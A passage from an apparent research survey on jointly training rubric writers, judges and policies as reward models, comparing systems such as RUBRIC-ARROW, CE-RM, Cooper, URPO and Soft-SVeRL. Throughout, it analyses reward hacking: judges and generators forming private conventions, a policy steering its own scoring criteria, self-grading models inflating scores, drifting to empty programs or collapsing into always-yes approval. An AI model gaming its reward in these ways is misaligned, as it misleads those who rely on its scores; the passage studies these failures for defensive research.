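| Generator | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With raw rewards, 0.64 of the generator's variance of 0.80 comes from the second term, even though no rubric is better than another. Subtracting the average reward removes this part but increases the judge's variance. A wrong verdict earns a raw reward of 0 and contributes nothing, but after subtraction its reward becomes −0.8. Its gradient is also four times as long as that of the correct verdict, because the two gradients, weighted by their probabilities, must sum to zero. GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales both variances equally, so it does not change which is larger. The example shows that the theorem's conclusion need not hold for the algorithm that Xu and colleagues used. It does not show that real judges have noisier gradients, because it keeps the simplification that only the verdict is random.

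*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, states that alternating updates have been proven to reduce variance compared with joint optimisation. The theorem does not prove this, because it compares the judge phase with the generator phase and does not analyse simultaneous updates.

A simpler reason to start with the judge is that a more accurate judge gives the generator a more reliable reward. If $p$ rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.21 to 0.16. But better rubrics can also make the judge's task easier, so the best order has to be determined by experiment.

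### What happened when the generator went first

Xu and colleagues trained a second version of Rubric-ARM with the two phases in the opposite order. Average accuracy over ten benchmark scores fell from 74.8% to 72.4%, and from 76.2% to 74.9% with a majority vote over five judgments.

Most of the drop in single-judgment accuracy came from Precise IF, the part of RewardBench2 that tests how well precise instructions are followed, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. This accounts for about 1.75 of the 2.4 points. The other nine scores fell by 0.8 points on average, though four of them rose, including chat on RewardBench (89.4% to 93.2%). With voting, accuracy on Precise IF fell less, from 46.2% to 39.4%, so many of the extra errors were inconsistent from one judgment to the next.

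Removing the format term similarly reduced single-judgment accuracy on Precise IF, to 25.6%. Since two unrelated changes each lowered this score by 16 or 17 points, it may be sensitive to many details of training. Several training runs in each order would make the experiment more convincing, but Xu and colleagues report only one.

Reversing the order also changes which model trains last. The reversed schedule ends with a judge phase, so its final judge has trained on rubrics from the final generator. It did worse overall, even though this should be an advantage. The result supports training the judge first, but it does not separate the effect of starting with the judge from that of finishing with the generator. Jiang and colleagues kept the judge-first order for RUBRIC-ARROW without testing the reverse.

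### Convergence within one phase

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about the optimisation itself. Let $L_b$ be the function that GRPO climbs in phase $b$, which can be either the judge phase or the generator phase. After $T$ updates, the first theorem gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla L_b(\theta_b^t)\big\|^2 = O(T^{-1/2}).$$

The left side is the average squared steepness of $L_b$ during the phase. Its upper bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of updates halves the bound. The proof assumes that $L_b$ is smooth, the gradient estimates are correct on average and have bounded variance, and the step size is small enough.

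The second theorem concerns the true expected reward $J_b$, which GRPO optimizes only approximately. It adds three error terms. One shrinks as the group of rollouts grows, while the other two come from outdated samples and clipping and do not shrink with more updates. The theorem assumes that the gap between the gradients of $L_b$ and $J_b$ is bounded, but does not estimate its size.

The objective can be nearly flat even when the judge scores poorly, because pairs it consistently misranks provide no gradient, as explained earlier. Training could therefore converge, in the sense of the theorems, with many such pairs still misranked.

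Both theorems also assume the other model is fixed. Jiang and colleagues claim guarantees only for each phase, and these do not combine into a guarantee for the whole loop because RUBRIC-ARROW's phases have different objectives. Only the judge's reward averages over gradings, and only the generator's includes the length bonus. The judge phase should increase $J_j$ and the generator phase should increase $J_r$, but nothing prevents the generator phase from lowering $J_j$.

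The length bonus shows how this could happen. Suppose a long rubric ranks a pair correctly 90% of the time. Its expected reward is $0.90 - 0.10 = 0.80$. A shorter rubric is right only 87% of the time but earns the bonus whenever it is right, so its expected reward is $1.1 \times 0.87 - 0.13 \approx 0.83$. The generator phase would favour the shorter rubric despite its lower accuracy, and the next judge phase would start with less accurate rankings.

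The two objectives mostly agree because both reward the correct order, so large setbacks seem unlikely. The finished scorer is also more accurate than the warmed-up one. But Jiang and colleagues did not report accuracy after each round, so it is unclear whether the second and third rounds helped.

### Conventions private to the pair

A generator and a judge that train together may learn conventions that work only between them. Suppose preferred responses to requests for advice tend to be longer. The generator could learn to include the criterion "The response should be thoughtful" for such requests, and the judge could learn to mark it as true for long responses. The pair would rank its training data well, but a different judge, or a person checking why a response scored badly, would read "thoughtful" in its ordinary sense.

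*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a worse version of this risk in a system where one model both solves tasks and writes the rubrics for them. If both roles trained on the same task reward, they could adapt to each other and inflate the rubric scores without producing better solutions. The paper instead rewards a rubric when its scores rank several attempts in the same order as their verified outcomes.

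RUBRIC-ARROW limits the danger in two ways. The reward depends on an outside preference label, so the models can't raise it by agreeing on the wrong response. The generator also never sees the responses, so it can only use its rubrics to signal what tends to win for a given kind of prompt. A penalty on drift from the warmed-up models also discourages strange wording, although its weight is only 0.001. ARCO uses a similar penalty to stop its rubrics from turning into meaningless tokens that reduce the training loss. Freezing one model at a time offers less protection, because the two can still adapt to each other in turn.

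Exchanging partners would reveal such conventions. A developer could train two pairs from different random seeds or data, then test all four combinations of generator and judge. If $A_{ik}$ is the accuracy of generator $i$ with judge $k$, the advantage of original partners is

$$\frac{A_{11} + A_{22}}{2} - \frac{A_{12} + A_{21}}{2}.$$

Each generator and each judge appears once in the original pairs and once in the exchanged pairs, so a pair that is better overall does not distort the result. If original partners average 73% and exchanged partners 72.8%, both judges apply the rubrics in nearly the same way. If exchanged partners average 68%, about five points depend on conventions shared only by the original partners. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report such a test.

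The closest evidence comes from *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave rubrics from three trained generators to an outside judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Two of its test sets, the hard chat pairs from RewardBench and the chat pairs from RM-Bench, have the same names as sets used to test the generators' own judges.

| Generator | Hard chat, own judge | Hard chat, outside judge | RM-Bench chat, own judge | RM-Bench chat, outside judge |
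|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM (separate training) | 74.1% | 74.9% | 65.7% | 66.2% |
| Rubric-ARM (joint training) | 79.6% | 78.3% | 69.2% | 68.1% |
| RUBRIC-ARROW (joint training) | 79.2% | 79.1% | 67.8% | 62.6% |

The separately trained generator did slightly better with the outside judge, and the two jointly trained ones did slightly or clearly worse. Private conventions would produce this pattern, but most of the differences are about a point or less. The exception, RUBRIC-ARROW's loss of 5.2 points on RM-Bench, may have another cause. Yang and colleagues used true/false verdicts, gave every criterion the same weight and counted ties as half correct. RUBRIC-ARROW's rubrics therefore lost both the extra weight on hard rules and the margins that keep short rubrics from producing many ties.

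Across Yang and colleagues' nine test sets, which include maths, code and safety, RUBRIC-ARROW's rubrics averaged 63.9%, compared with 68.0% for Rubric-RM's and 68.5% for Rubric-ARM's. Jiang and colleagues trained RUBRIC-ARROW's generator on general-domain data, so some of this gap may be due to unfamiliar subjects. On the hard chat pairs, which are closer to that data, RUBRIC-ARROW's rubrics were the best of the three even with a judge they were not trained for, so at least on chat, most of what the generator learned did not depend on the judge it was trained with.

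*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) tests a trained generator with several judges, including one from a different model family. Its rubrics were better than those of two untrained generators under every judge. But all these judges were frozen, so none had learned to interpret the generator's wording in a special way. The result shows that a generator's training can transfer to new judges, but not whether a jointly trained judge works well with rubrics from other sources. Giving RUBRIC-ARROW's judge the expert rubrics from RubricBench would help test this. If it ranked responses less accurately with them than an untrained judge did, it would probably have learned to read rubrics in a way that suits only its own generator.

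## One model that writes the criteria and scores the response

RUBRIC-ARROW and Rubric-ARM each consist of two trained models, but a single model can also write the criteria and grade against them. Each training step then updates the weights used for both tasks, so training doesn't need to alternate between phases. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM this way in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, and Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, later did the same with smaller models. The three systems differ mainly in what the model reads before it writes the criteria and in how the training reward reaches those criteria.

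### What the model reads first

DeepSeek-GRM normally reads the prompt and all the candidate responses together. It writes weighted criteria, an analysis comparing the candidates, and a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each candidate. Liu, Wang and colleagues call it pointwise because every response gets its own score, but the competing responses can influence that score, which cannot happen in RUBRIC-ARROW. The model applies the same criteria to all the candidates in one call. Scoring another candidate later requires a new call, which may produce different criteria.

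PaTaRM reads the prompt, one response and a fixed rubric for the type of task, such as usefulness for chat or correctness and logic for maths. It then adds one to three criteria of its own and gives an overall score out of 10. This makes it a pointwise scorer, but it may grade two responses to the same prompt on different criteria. In one of Jian and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a very easy way to clean a showerhead. PaTaRM graded an answer about soaking it in vinegar on usefulness, simplicity and safety, and gave it 8.3. It graded an answer about scrubbing on the same three criteria plus comprehensiveness, and gave it 4.8. The second answer got 4 out of 10 for comprehensiveness. If all criteria counted equally, leaving that one out would raise the answer's average from 4.75 to 5. That is too small a change to affect the ranking here, but it could reverse the order of two responses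 of similar quality.

CE-RM writes its criteria from the prompt alone. In the second turn of the same conversation, it receives one response, scores it from 0 to 5 on each criterion, and gives an overall score from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. It therefore uses the same criteria to score every response to a prompt, as in RUBRIC-ARROW. But CE-RM may add a criterion called "Other Point(s)" for a response with strengths or weaknesses that the list doesn't cover.

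In all three, the model determines how much each criterion counts toward the overall score instead of using a fixed formula. The balance among criteria can vary from one response to the next.

Criteria written after reading a response can cover faults that nobody would have predicted from the prompt, but they make scores harder to compare across responses. GRPO rewards a response for scoring above its group's average, so a response can gain simply because its criteria are easier. A policy might even learn to influence the criteria used to score it. For example, it could add safety warnings that lead the scorer to introduce a safety criterion, which the response then passes.

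Hu and colleagues tested the effect with Qwen3-Max, a large commercial model they did not train further. The model scored responses without explicit criteria, with criteria written after reading each response, or with one list of criteria written from the prompt.

| Benchmark | Responses per prompt | No explicit criteria | Separate criteria for each response | One list per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
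| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| RewardBench2 | 4 | 76.7% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

The advantage of one shared list of criteria over separate criteria grows from 0.3 to 1.5 points as the number of responses increases. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that shared criteria matter more when there are more responses. This explanation is plausible, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and subject, and RewardBench leaves little room for improvement.

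Another version of CE-RM writes separate criteria for each response after reading it, instead of one list shared by all responses to a prompt. Both versions were used as the reward for training a policy that started at 66.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a strong language model judges answers to difficult user requests. With four rollouts per prompt, the policy reached 71.0 with separate criteria and 75.7 with a shared list. With eight rollouts, the scores were 72.1 and 77.6. However, the version with separate criteria writes them in the same output as its grades, so the criteria get no reward of their own. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of grading responses by the same criteria from the effect of giving the criteria their own reward.

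### How the reward reaches the criteria

DeepSeek-GRM has the simplest reward. If $S_i$ is the score of response $i$ and response $b$ is the best according to the label, an output earns

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_b > S_i \text{ for every other response } i, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When a single response is labelled correct or incorrect, the output earns a reward of 1 if its score matches the label. Liu, Wang and colleagues use no format reward and instead penalise drift from the starting model with a weight of 0.08, 80 times the weight in RUBRIC-ARROW. When the weight was too small, the model tended to collapse on some types of prompt.

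PaTaRM learns from pairs. Like RUBRIC-ARROW, which appeared seven months later, it compares each grading with the average of the other response's gradings. For a grading of the preferred response with score $s_m^+$, the reward is

$$R_m^+ = \mathbb{1}\big[s_m^+ > \bar s^-\big]\, f\big(s_m^+ - \bar s^-\big) + R_{\text{format}},$$

and the other response's gradings follow the mirror image of this rule. The format term is 0 for a well-formed output, −0.5 for incorrect tags and −1 for an invalid score.

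Jian and colleagues tried two versions of $f$. The constant version gives a reward of 1.3 for any lead, and the tiered version gives 1.2 for a lead of up to two points and 1.4 for a larger one. Suppose two gradings give the preferred response scores of 9 and 6, against an average of 5. Both earn 1.3 under the constant version, but under the tiered version the 9 earns 1.4 and the 6 earns 1.2. The tiered version can therefore provide a training signal even when every grading is on the right side of the threshold, which RUBRIC-ARROW's reward cannot. With the constant version, the eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy collapsed late in training. Jian and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, since a tiny lead earned the same reward as a clear one. RUBRIC-ARROW also gives the same reward for any lead.

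PaTaRM's scores also show that such a reward lets their general level drift. Over 160 training steps, the eight-billion-parameter model's average score for preferred responses fell from 7.8 to 6.7, while its average for rejected ones fell further, from 4.5 to 2.0, so the gap between them widened.

In DeepSeek-GRM and PaTaRM, the model writes the criteria and the scores in one output, which receives one reward. If the model writes good criteria but then misreads the response, GRPO discourages both the criteria and the misreading. Good criteria should still receive a higher reward on average, but the model needs many rollouts to learn this.

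CE-RM rewards the two steps separately. For each training pair, the model writes four lists of criteria and then grades each response twice under each list, which makes 4 lists and 16 gradings. The reward of a list is the share of comparisons that the preferred response wins under it:

$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[s_j^+ > s_k^-\big], \qquad n = 2.$$

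The reward for a grading of the preferred response is the fraction of the other response's gradings, under the same list of criteria, that have a lower score. For a grading of the other response, the reward is the fraction of the preferred response's gradings under that list that have a higher score. Badly formatted gradings get no reward. Suppose the preferred response scores 8 and 6.5 under one list and the other response scores 7 and 5. The preferred response scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the list gets a reward of 0.75. The gradings of 8 and 5 each get 1, and those of 6.5 and 7 each get 0.5.

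GRPO then compares lists only with other lists, and gradings only with other gradings of the same response, so a good list doesn't lose all of its reward because of one careless grading. But a list's quality still affects how its gradings compare with others, because the eight gradings in a group come from four different lists. An ordinary grading under a good list may look better than a careful one under a bad list.

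Hu and colleagues also varied the number of lists and gradings, and measured average accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Lists per prompt | Gradings per response and list | Total rollouts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 72.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 74.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 74.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 75.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 77.4% |

The setting with a single list of criteria did worst. GRPO has no other list to compare it with, so the criteria receive no reward signal of their own. At about 20 rollouts, accuracy rose with the number of lists, although four lists with one grading each did slightly worse than two lists with two gradings each.

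CE-RM updates both its criteria writing and its scoring in every step, each against the current version of the other, and its scores became steadily more consistent during training. Updating a generator and judge simultaneously can therefore work, at least when the two abilities share weights and start from a warm-up, although Xu and colleagues claim that it is unstable.

### Results and the contribution of the criteria

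The accuracies below are averages over different sets of benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a column.

| | DeepSeek-GRM | PaTaRM | CE-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Gemma-2-27B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
| Preference data for reinforcement learning | 237,000 examples | 20,853 pairs | about 5,700 pairs |
| Benchmarks in the average | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy after warm-up | 68.8% | 72.4% | 76.5% |
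| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 69.9% | 81.5% | 81.1% |

All three papers report results on RewardBench, where DeepSeek-GRM scored 86.0%, PaTaRM 84.3% and CE-RM 89.0%. CE-RM did best despite being the smallest model, but it had a newer base model than DeepSeek-GRM and was trained on heavily filtered pairs. Hu and colleagues started with pairs that an untrained model often ranked wrongly, then kept those that Qwen3-Max could rank consistently under at least one list of criteria.

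PaTaRM's warm-up did not improve its accuracy. Untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 74.6% on the same two benchmarks, so all the improvement came from reinforcement learning, unlike in RUBRIC-ARROW. Jian and colleagues limited the warm-up to one pass over the data at a low learning rate, to teach the format without changing much else.

Experiments in all three papers suggest that the criteria help by a few points at most. DeepSeek-GRM's average fell from 69.9% to 67.5% when it did not write criteria. In PaTaRM, adding the model's own criteria to the fixed rubrics raised peak accuracy on RewardBench from 80.4% to 81.4%. For CE-RM, Hu and colleagues had the fully trained model grade with criteria from the warmed-up version, and its average fell from 81.1% to 80.0%. Better grading thus accounted for 3.5 of the 4.6 points that reinforcement learning added, and better criteria for the other 1.1. The split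 might have been different if they had changed the criteria before the grading.

Repeated scoring added about as much as the criteria did. CE-RM's average over five benchmarks rose from 77.4% to 80.2% when it graded each response four times and averaged the scores, partly because this breaks ties. DeepSeek-GRM writes new criteria for every sample and adds up the scores. On one coding prompt, three samples gave the worse response 8, 5 and 7, and the better one 8, 9 and 10. The first sample was a tie, but the totals were 20 and 27. With 32 samples, DeepSeek-GRM's average rose to 71.0%. It reached 72.8% when a second reward model predicted which samples were correct and discarded the less promising half.

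### One model compared with two

Sharing weights between the generator and the judge halves the memory needed to run them, but saves only about a ninth during training if the alternative is to train two separate models in turns. An eight-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so two separate models need 32 gigabytes. Training one model typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes, before counting intermediate results. Running the other model at the same time adds 16 gigabytes, for a total of 144. A policy that grades its own responses would not need a separate scorer.

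A developer could also share one base model and train separate adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, for writing criteria and scoring responses. This would keep most of the memory saving of a single model without forcing both tasks to use identical weights. Zangooei and colleagues used a similar setup for their pointwise judges, with one copy of Qwen3-8B and a separate adapter for each criterion.

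The number of calls depends on when the model writes the criteria, not on whether it shares weights with the judge. For eight responses, CE-RM and RUBRIC-ARROW both need nine calls, one for the criteria and eight for the grades. PaTaRM needs eight, but each is longer because the model writes criteria again every time. DeepSeek-GRM needs only one, unless it repeats the scoring. CE-RM has a small advantage over a setup with two separate models because it can reuse its internal computations from the first turn when it grades, whereas a separate judge has to process the prompt and the criteria from the beginning.

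Credit assignment doesn't depend on sharing weights either. CE-RM gives the criteria their own reward with one set of weights, and two models could use the same formulas. With shared weights, a reward for better grading also changes how the model writes criteria, and a reward for better criteria also changes how it grades. If the reasoning that Zangooei and colleagues applied to grading and comparing holds here, this does more harm the further apart the best weights for the two tasks are, but none of the three papers measures that distance. Practice at one task might also improve the other.

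A generator and a judge are easier to change independently when they are separate models. Liu and Wang retrained ReVeR's generator while keeping its judge fixed, so they could attribute the change in its rubrics to that training. When the two share weights, the source of a change is harder to find. Hu and colleagues mention that giving CE-RM tools helped with maths, code and factual questions but made it worse at general chat. The decline might have come from its criteria, its grading or both.

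Still, a developer can run two versions of a shared model side by side, as Hu and colleagues did with the old criteria. Criteria can also work with an unrelated model. Liu, Wang and colleagues swapped criteria between DeepSeek-GRM and GPT-4o and measured accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat pairs. For GPT-4o, they used only criteria that had led it to the right answer.

| Source of the criteria | Graded by GPT-4o | Graded by DeepSeek-GRM |
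|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 78.1% | 78.3% |

Swapping criteria between the models comes close to testing whether a generator and a judge share private conventions. GPT-4o did slightly better with DeepSeek-GRM's criteria than with its own, while DeepSeek-GRM did 1.3 points worse with GPT-4o's. Averaged over the two graders, accuracy is half a point higher with a model's own criteria (78.05%) than with the other model's (77.55%). On a second test set, of precise instructions, the difference is a quarter of a point. Selecting GPT-4o's successful criteria probably inflates both differences. DeepSeek-GRM's criteria therefore seem to mean much the same to another model, even though the same weights learned to write and to apply them.

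### ReVeR's comparison of the systems

None of the three papers trains a two-model version of its own system for comparison. Liu and Wang compare some of the systems with ReVeR on eleven benchmark scores. The four-billion-parameter CE-RM averages 64.0%, and the eight-billion-parameter PaTaRM averages 58.0%. Rubric-ARM, which uses separate eight-billion-parameter models, averages 66.3%.

Rubric-ARM's lead of 2.3 points over CE-RM does not show that separate weights are better. Each of its models is twice the size of CE-RM, and the systems learned from different preference pairs and teachers. Rubric-ARM's judge also receives both responses and must choose one, while CE-RM scores them separately on a scale with 21 values and can give a tie. Which system leads also depends on the subject. Rubric-ARM leads 70.8% to 61.2% on pairs about precise instructions, but CE-RM leads 76.5% to 62.4% on reasoning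 questions from JudgeBench. CE-RM and PaTaRM each use one set of weights for writing criteria and scoring, yet they differ by six points, so other design choices clearly can change results by more than 2.3 points.

The protocol also varies somewhat across baselines, because Liu and Wang took figures from the original papers where they could and ran the released models otherwise. They list PaTaRM at 68.6% on RewardBench's hard chat pairs, whereas Jian and colleagues report 74.3%. PaTaRM relies on a fixed rubric for each type of task, so the choice of rubric may explain part of the difference.

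A fair test would compare two versions trained from the same base model, with the same preference pairs, warm-up and rewards. One version would use a single set of weights to write criteria and grade responses, and the other would use a separately trained copy for each task. CE-RM's rewards would suit this experiment because they already score the criteria and the gradings separately.

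## Training the judge together with the model it scores

In the systems described so far, the generator writes the criteria, and the responses come from a fixed set of preference pairs. In another family of systems, the generator is the policy, and the judge trains on responses the policy has just written. In most of these systems, the judge's scores also serve as the policy's reward.

### A judge that the policy can change

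A judge that keeps training on the policy's latest responses can adapt as those responses drift from the original training data, so it has a chance to learn about any trick the policy uses to raise its score.

The drawback is that the policy may now gain by changing its judge. Let $r_\phi(x,y)$ be the score from a judge with weights $\phi$, and let $\theta$ be the policy's weights. The average reward is

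$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big].$$

With a frozen judge, the policy can raise $J$ only by writing responses that score higher. If one model plays both roles, then $\phi = \theta$ and the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

The first term makes high-scoring responses more probable. The second raises the scores of responses the policy already writes.

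Suppose 20% of a policy's responses are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The average reward is 0.42. If the policy improves until 50% of its responses are good, the average reward rises to 0.60. It also rises to 0.60 if the policy stays the same and the judge starts passing 52.5% of the bad responses.

GRPO normally treats the score as a constant, so it follows only the first term. But in a joint system the judge is also being trained, and if generous grades bring it a higher reward, the second term returns. Joint training therefore needs an anchor, a source of information outside both models about what makes a response good. RUBRIC-ARROW uses preference labels as its anchor.

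### Two models updated in every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the policy and the judge as separate models and uses maths problems with known answers. The judge, VerifyRM, is a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier that takes the question, the reference answer and one response, and scores the response between 0 and 1 without generating any text.

Each training step has two stages. In the first, the policy writes 16 responses to each question, the judge scores them, and GRPO updates the policy. In the second, a rule-based checker called Math-Verify identifies the responses with the right final answer, and the system picks one at random. An assistant model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The judge then trains on the original and rewritten responses as a pair, using the Bradley–Terry loss on its raw scores before they are converted to the range from 0 to 1. The judge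 doesn't train on questions without a valid pair.

The checker is too strict to supply the reward directly. On a test set called VerifyBench, it rejected 204 of the 549 correct responses, because it often fails to find an answer written in an unusual format. But 345 of the 360 responses it accepted were correct, so Cooper uses it mainly to find correct responses. Cooper also uses the checker to confirm that the rewritten response is wrong. A rejection is weaker evidence, since 204 of the 738 responses the checker rejected on VerifyBench were correct. Such mistakes are probably less likely in Cooper, because the assistant is told to make the answer wrong and starts from a response whose answer the checker could find.

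Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 problems and tested them on five maths benchmarks. The averages below come from the five individual scores.

| Reward for the policy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| VerifyRM, frozen | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| VerifyRM, updated in every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

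(The paper gives an average of 38.9% for the frozen judge with Qwen, which does not match the five scores in the same row.)

With the frozen judge, the Qwen policy's accuracy on one benchmark collapsed at around step 120 while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated judge, the reward stayed at around 0.5. The judge's own accuracy on VerifyBench was 89.4% at the start and stayed within half a point of 89.7% during training, so a judge can do well on a fixed test and still have weaknesses that make a policy's accuracy collapse.

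Cooper's lead over the rule-based checker is only half a point, which could be chance. Its lead over the frozen judge is far too large to be chance, but the experiment does not show that the judge needed fresh responses, because the updated judge was also trained on many more labelled pairs than the frozen one. A fairer control would train the judge on the same number of extra pairs, all made from the starting policy's responses.

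### One model in both roles

A policy can also be its own judge. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a blog post on the design and training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes using the policy as its own generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. Training improves the policy's writing and grading together.

In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement against a conventional one. They trained their model with GRPO on three kinds of data at once. On maths and coding problems, the reward comes from checking the answer. On preference data, the model reads several responses together and scores each one. Its reward is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs it ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. Four responses form six pairs, so ranking five correctly and one wrongly gives a reward of 0.67.

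On open-ended prompts, the model writes eight responses, then reads them all in one prompt and gives each a score, which becomes its reward. Under GRPO, the model would gain nothing by raising all eight scores by the same amount. Human and AI preference labels anchor the scoring. Lu and colleagues leave out the open-ended prompts for the first 100 steps so that the model learns to score responses before its scores are used as rewards.

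The conventional pipeline trains a separate generative reward model on the preference data, in the same format, then freezes it while the policy trains. The table compares the resulting policies on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judges answers to general instructions, and on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, a maths competition.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate | AlpacaEval, URPO | AIME, separate | AIME, URPO |
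|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.24 | 44.84 | 12.08 | 16.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 39.38 | 42.36 | 9.17 | 11.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.77 | 39.25 | 22.50 | 21.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B variant | 36.15 | 41.49 | 3.96 | 5.00 |

URPO did better on AlpacaEval in all four cases. The AIME results are less consistent, and on Qwen3-8B the separate reward model did slightly better. The paper highlights the 36% relative improvement in the first row, but AIME has 30 problems a year, so the difference amounts to between two and three problems out of 60.

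It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from self-grading. The policy in URPO practises grading on the preference data, whereas in the conventional pipeline only the reward model does. In an ablation without the open-ended prompts, the model never graded its own responses but still scored 14.37 on AIME, about halfway between the two results in the first row. Practice at grading other models' responses may therefore account for much of the improvement in maths. This practice did not help with general instructions, since this model's AlpacaEval score fell to 31.43 during training.

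The same ablation produced the paper's main result for ranking accuracy, 85.15% on RewardBench, compared with 83.55% for the separate reward model. This score and the AIME score of 16.46 appear together in the abstract but come from different models. A third model, trained without preference data, reached only 62.39% on RewardBench. Grading its own responses did little to teach it to judge, even with maths and coding answers to check its reasoning.

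Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, isolated the effect of grading practice. They trained some models only to solve maths problems and others only to decide whether their own solutions were right, with labels from a rule-based checker. Average accuracy at solving problems was about the same either way:

| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to grade |
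|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The models trained to grade also wrote shorter solutions, with the largest using about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models are better at recognising when a solution needs checking, so they write fewer checks that change nothing.

The reverse effect was weaker. Learning to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's grading accuracy, lowered the middle model's by nearly five points, and raised the largest model's by more than four. Improving at a task does not reliably make a model a better judge of it, which is a reason to train judging directly.

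### Empty programs and safe scores

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained one four-billion-parameter model to write programs and to compare them. Their method, V1-PairRL, maximises

$$J = J_{\text{writing}} + \lambda J_{\text{grading}}.$$

For each problem, the model writes four programs, and test cases determine which are correct. The model then reads pairs of these programs and gives each program a score, which the researchers rescale to a number $v$ between 0 and 1. The target $y$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. Each program contributes $1 - |v - y|$ if $v$ is within 0.2 of $y$ and 0 otherwise, and the grading reward is the average over the two programs. If the model gives a correct program 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.3, the first contributes 0.9 and the second contributes 0, for a reward of 0.45.

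Training bases the rewards for both the generator and the judge on test cases, and it never uses the model's own scores to reward its writing. Singh and colleagues still describe two ways training can go wrong.

One risk of joint training is that the model drifts towards writing empty programs. $J_{\text{grading}}$ is higher when programs are easy to grade, and empty programs are the easiest. The model can therefore give up the writing reward and earn the grading reward by correctly marking its own empty programs as wrong. Once all four programs for a problem fail, they earn the same writing reward, which gives GRPO no signal to steer the model back. The remedy is to train the grading only on pairs with at least one correct program, so that a set of empty programs earns nothing in either role. Chen and colleagues use a similar rule, discarding problems on which every solution was wrong.

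The other failure is a judge that scores every program near 0.5, which avoids large errors. The 0.2 threshold prevents this because a score of 0.5 then earns nothing. Avoiding large errors doesn't fully explain the failure, though. Without the threshold, a judge that is 70% sure a program is correct has an expected reward of 0.7 if it gives a score of 1, but only 0.5 if it gives a score of 0.5. Scoring near 0.5 makes the reward vary less but never raises its average, so the judge's scores presumably drifted towards 0.5 while it was still close to guessing.

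In the main test, each model wrote 16 programs per problem and chose one. V1-PairRL, using 32 pairwise comparisons per problem, solved 53.9% of the problems in one version of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. A version trained to grade each program separately solved 47.4%. The gaps on two other benchmarks were about seven points. Some of the difference may come from extra computation, since grading 16 programs separately takes only 16 gradings. Pointwise scores also tied often. On one problem, an untrained model gave 12 of 16 programs the maximum score of 10 and chose one that was too slow for large inputs.

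Training the model to judge programs also made it better at writing them. On the first attempt, V1-PairRL solved between 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points more problems than a model trained only to write, although it trained on half as many programs. Training on fresh programs also worked better than training on programs the starting model had written in advance. Cooper lacks this comparison, although the judge here is pairwise and its scores don't train the policy.

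### Always-yes collapse

When the policy's own grades serve as its reward, the judge can become more lenient until it approves nearly everything. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) calls this always-yes collapse. Its policy, the seven-billion-parameter Command R7B, follows instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. Another model turns each prompt into a checklist beforehand. The policy writes a response, then answers "yes" or "no" to each item, and the reward depends on the share of items marked "yes".

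In a run without safeguards, the generator and the judge both trained on this reward. Over 400 steps, the measured reward improved, but accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

The gradient at the start of this section explains part of the failure, since a "yes" raises the reward whether or not the response deserves it. Once the judge approves everything, the policy cannot recover, because all responses get the same reward. Dash and colleagues also point out that the model tends to miss the same mistakes when grading that it tends to make when writing.

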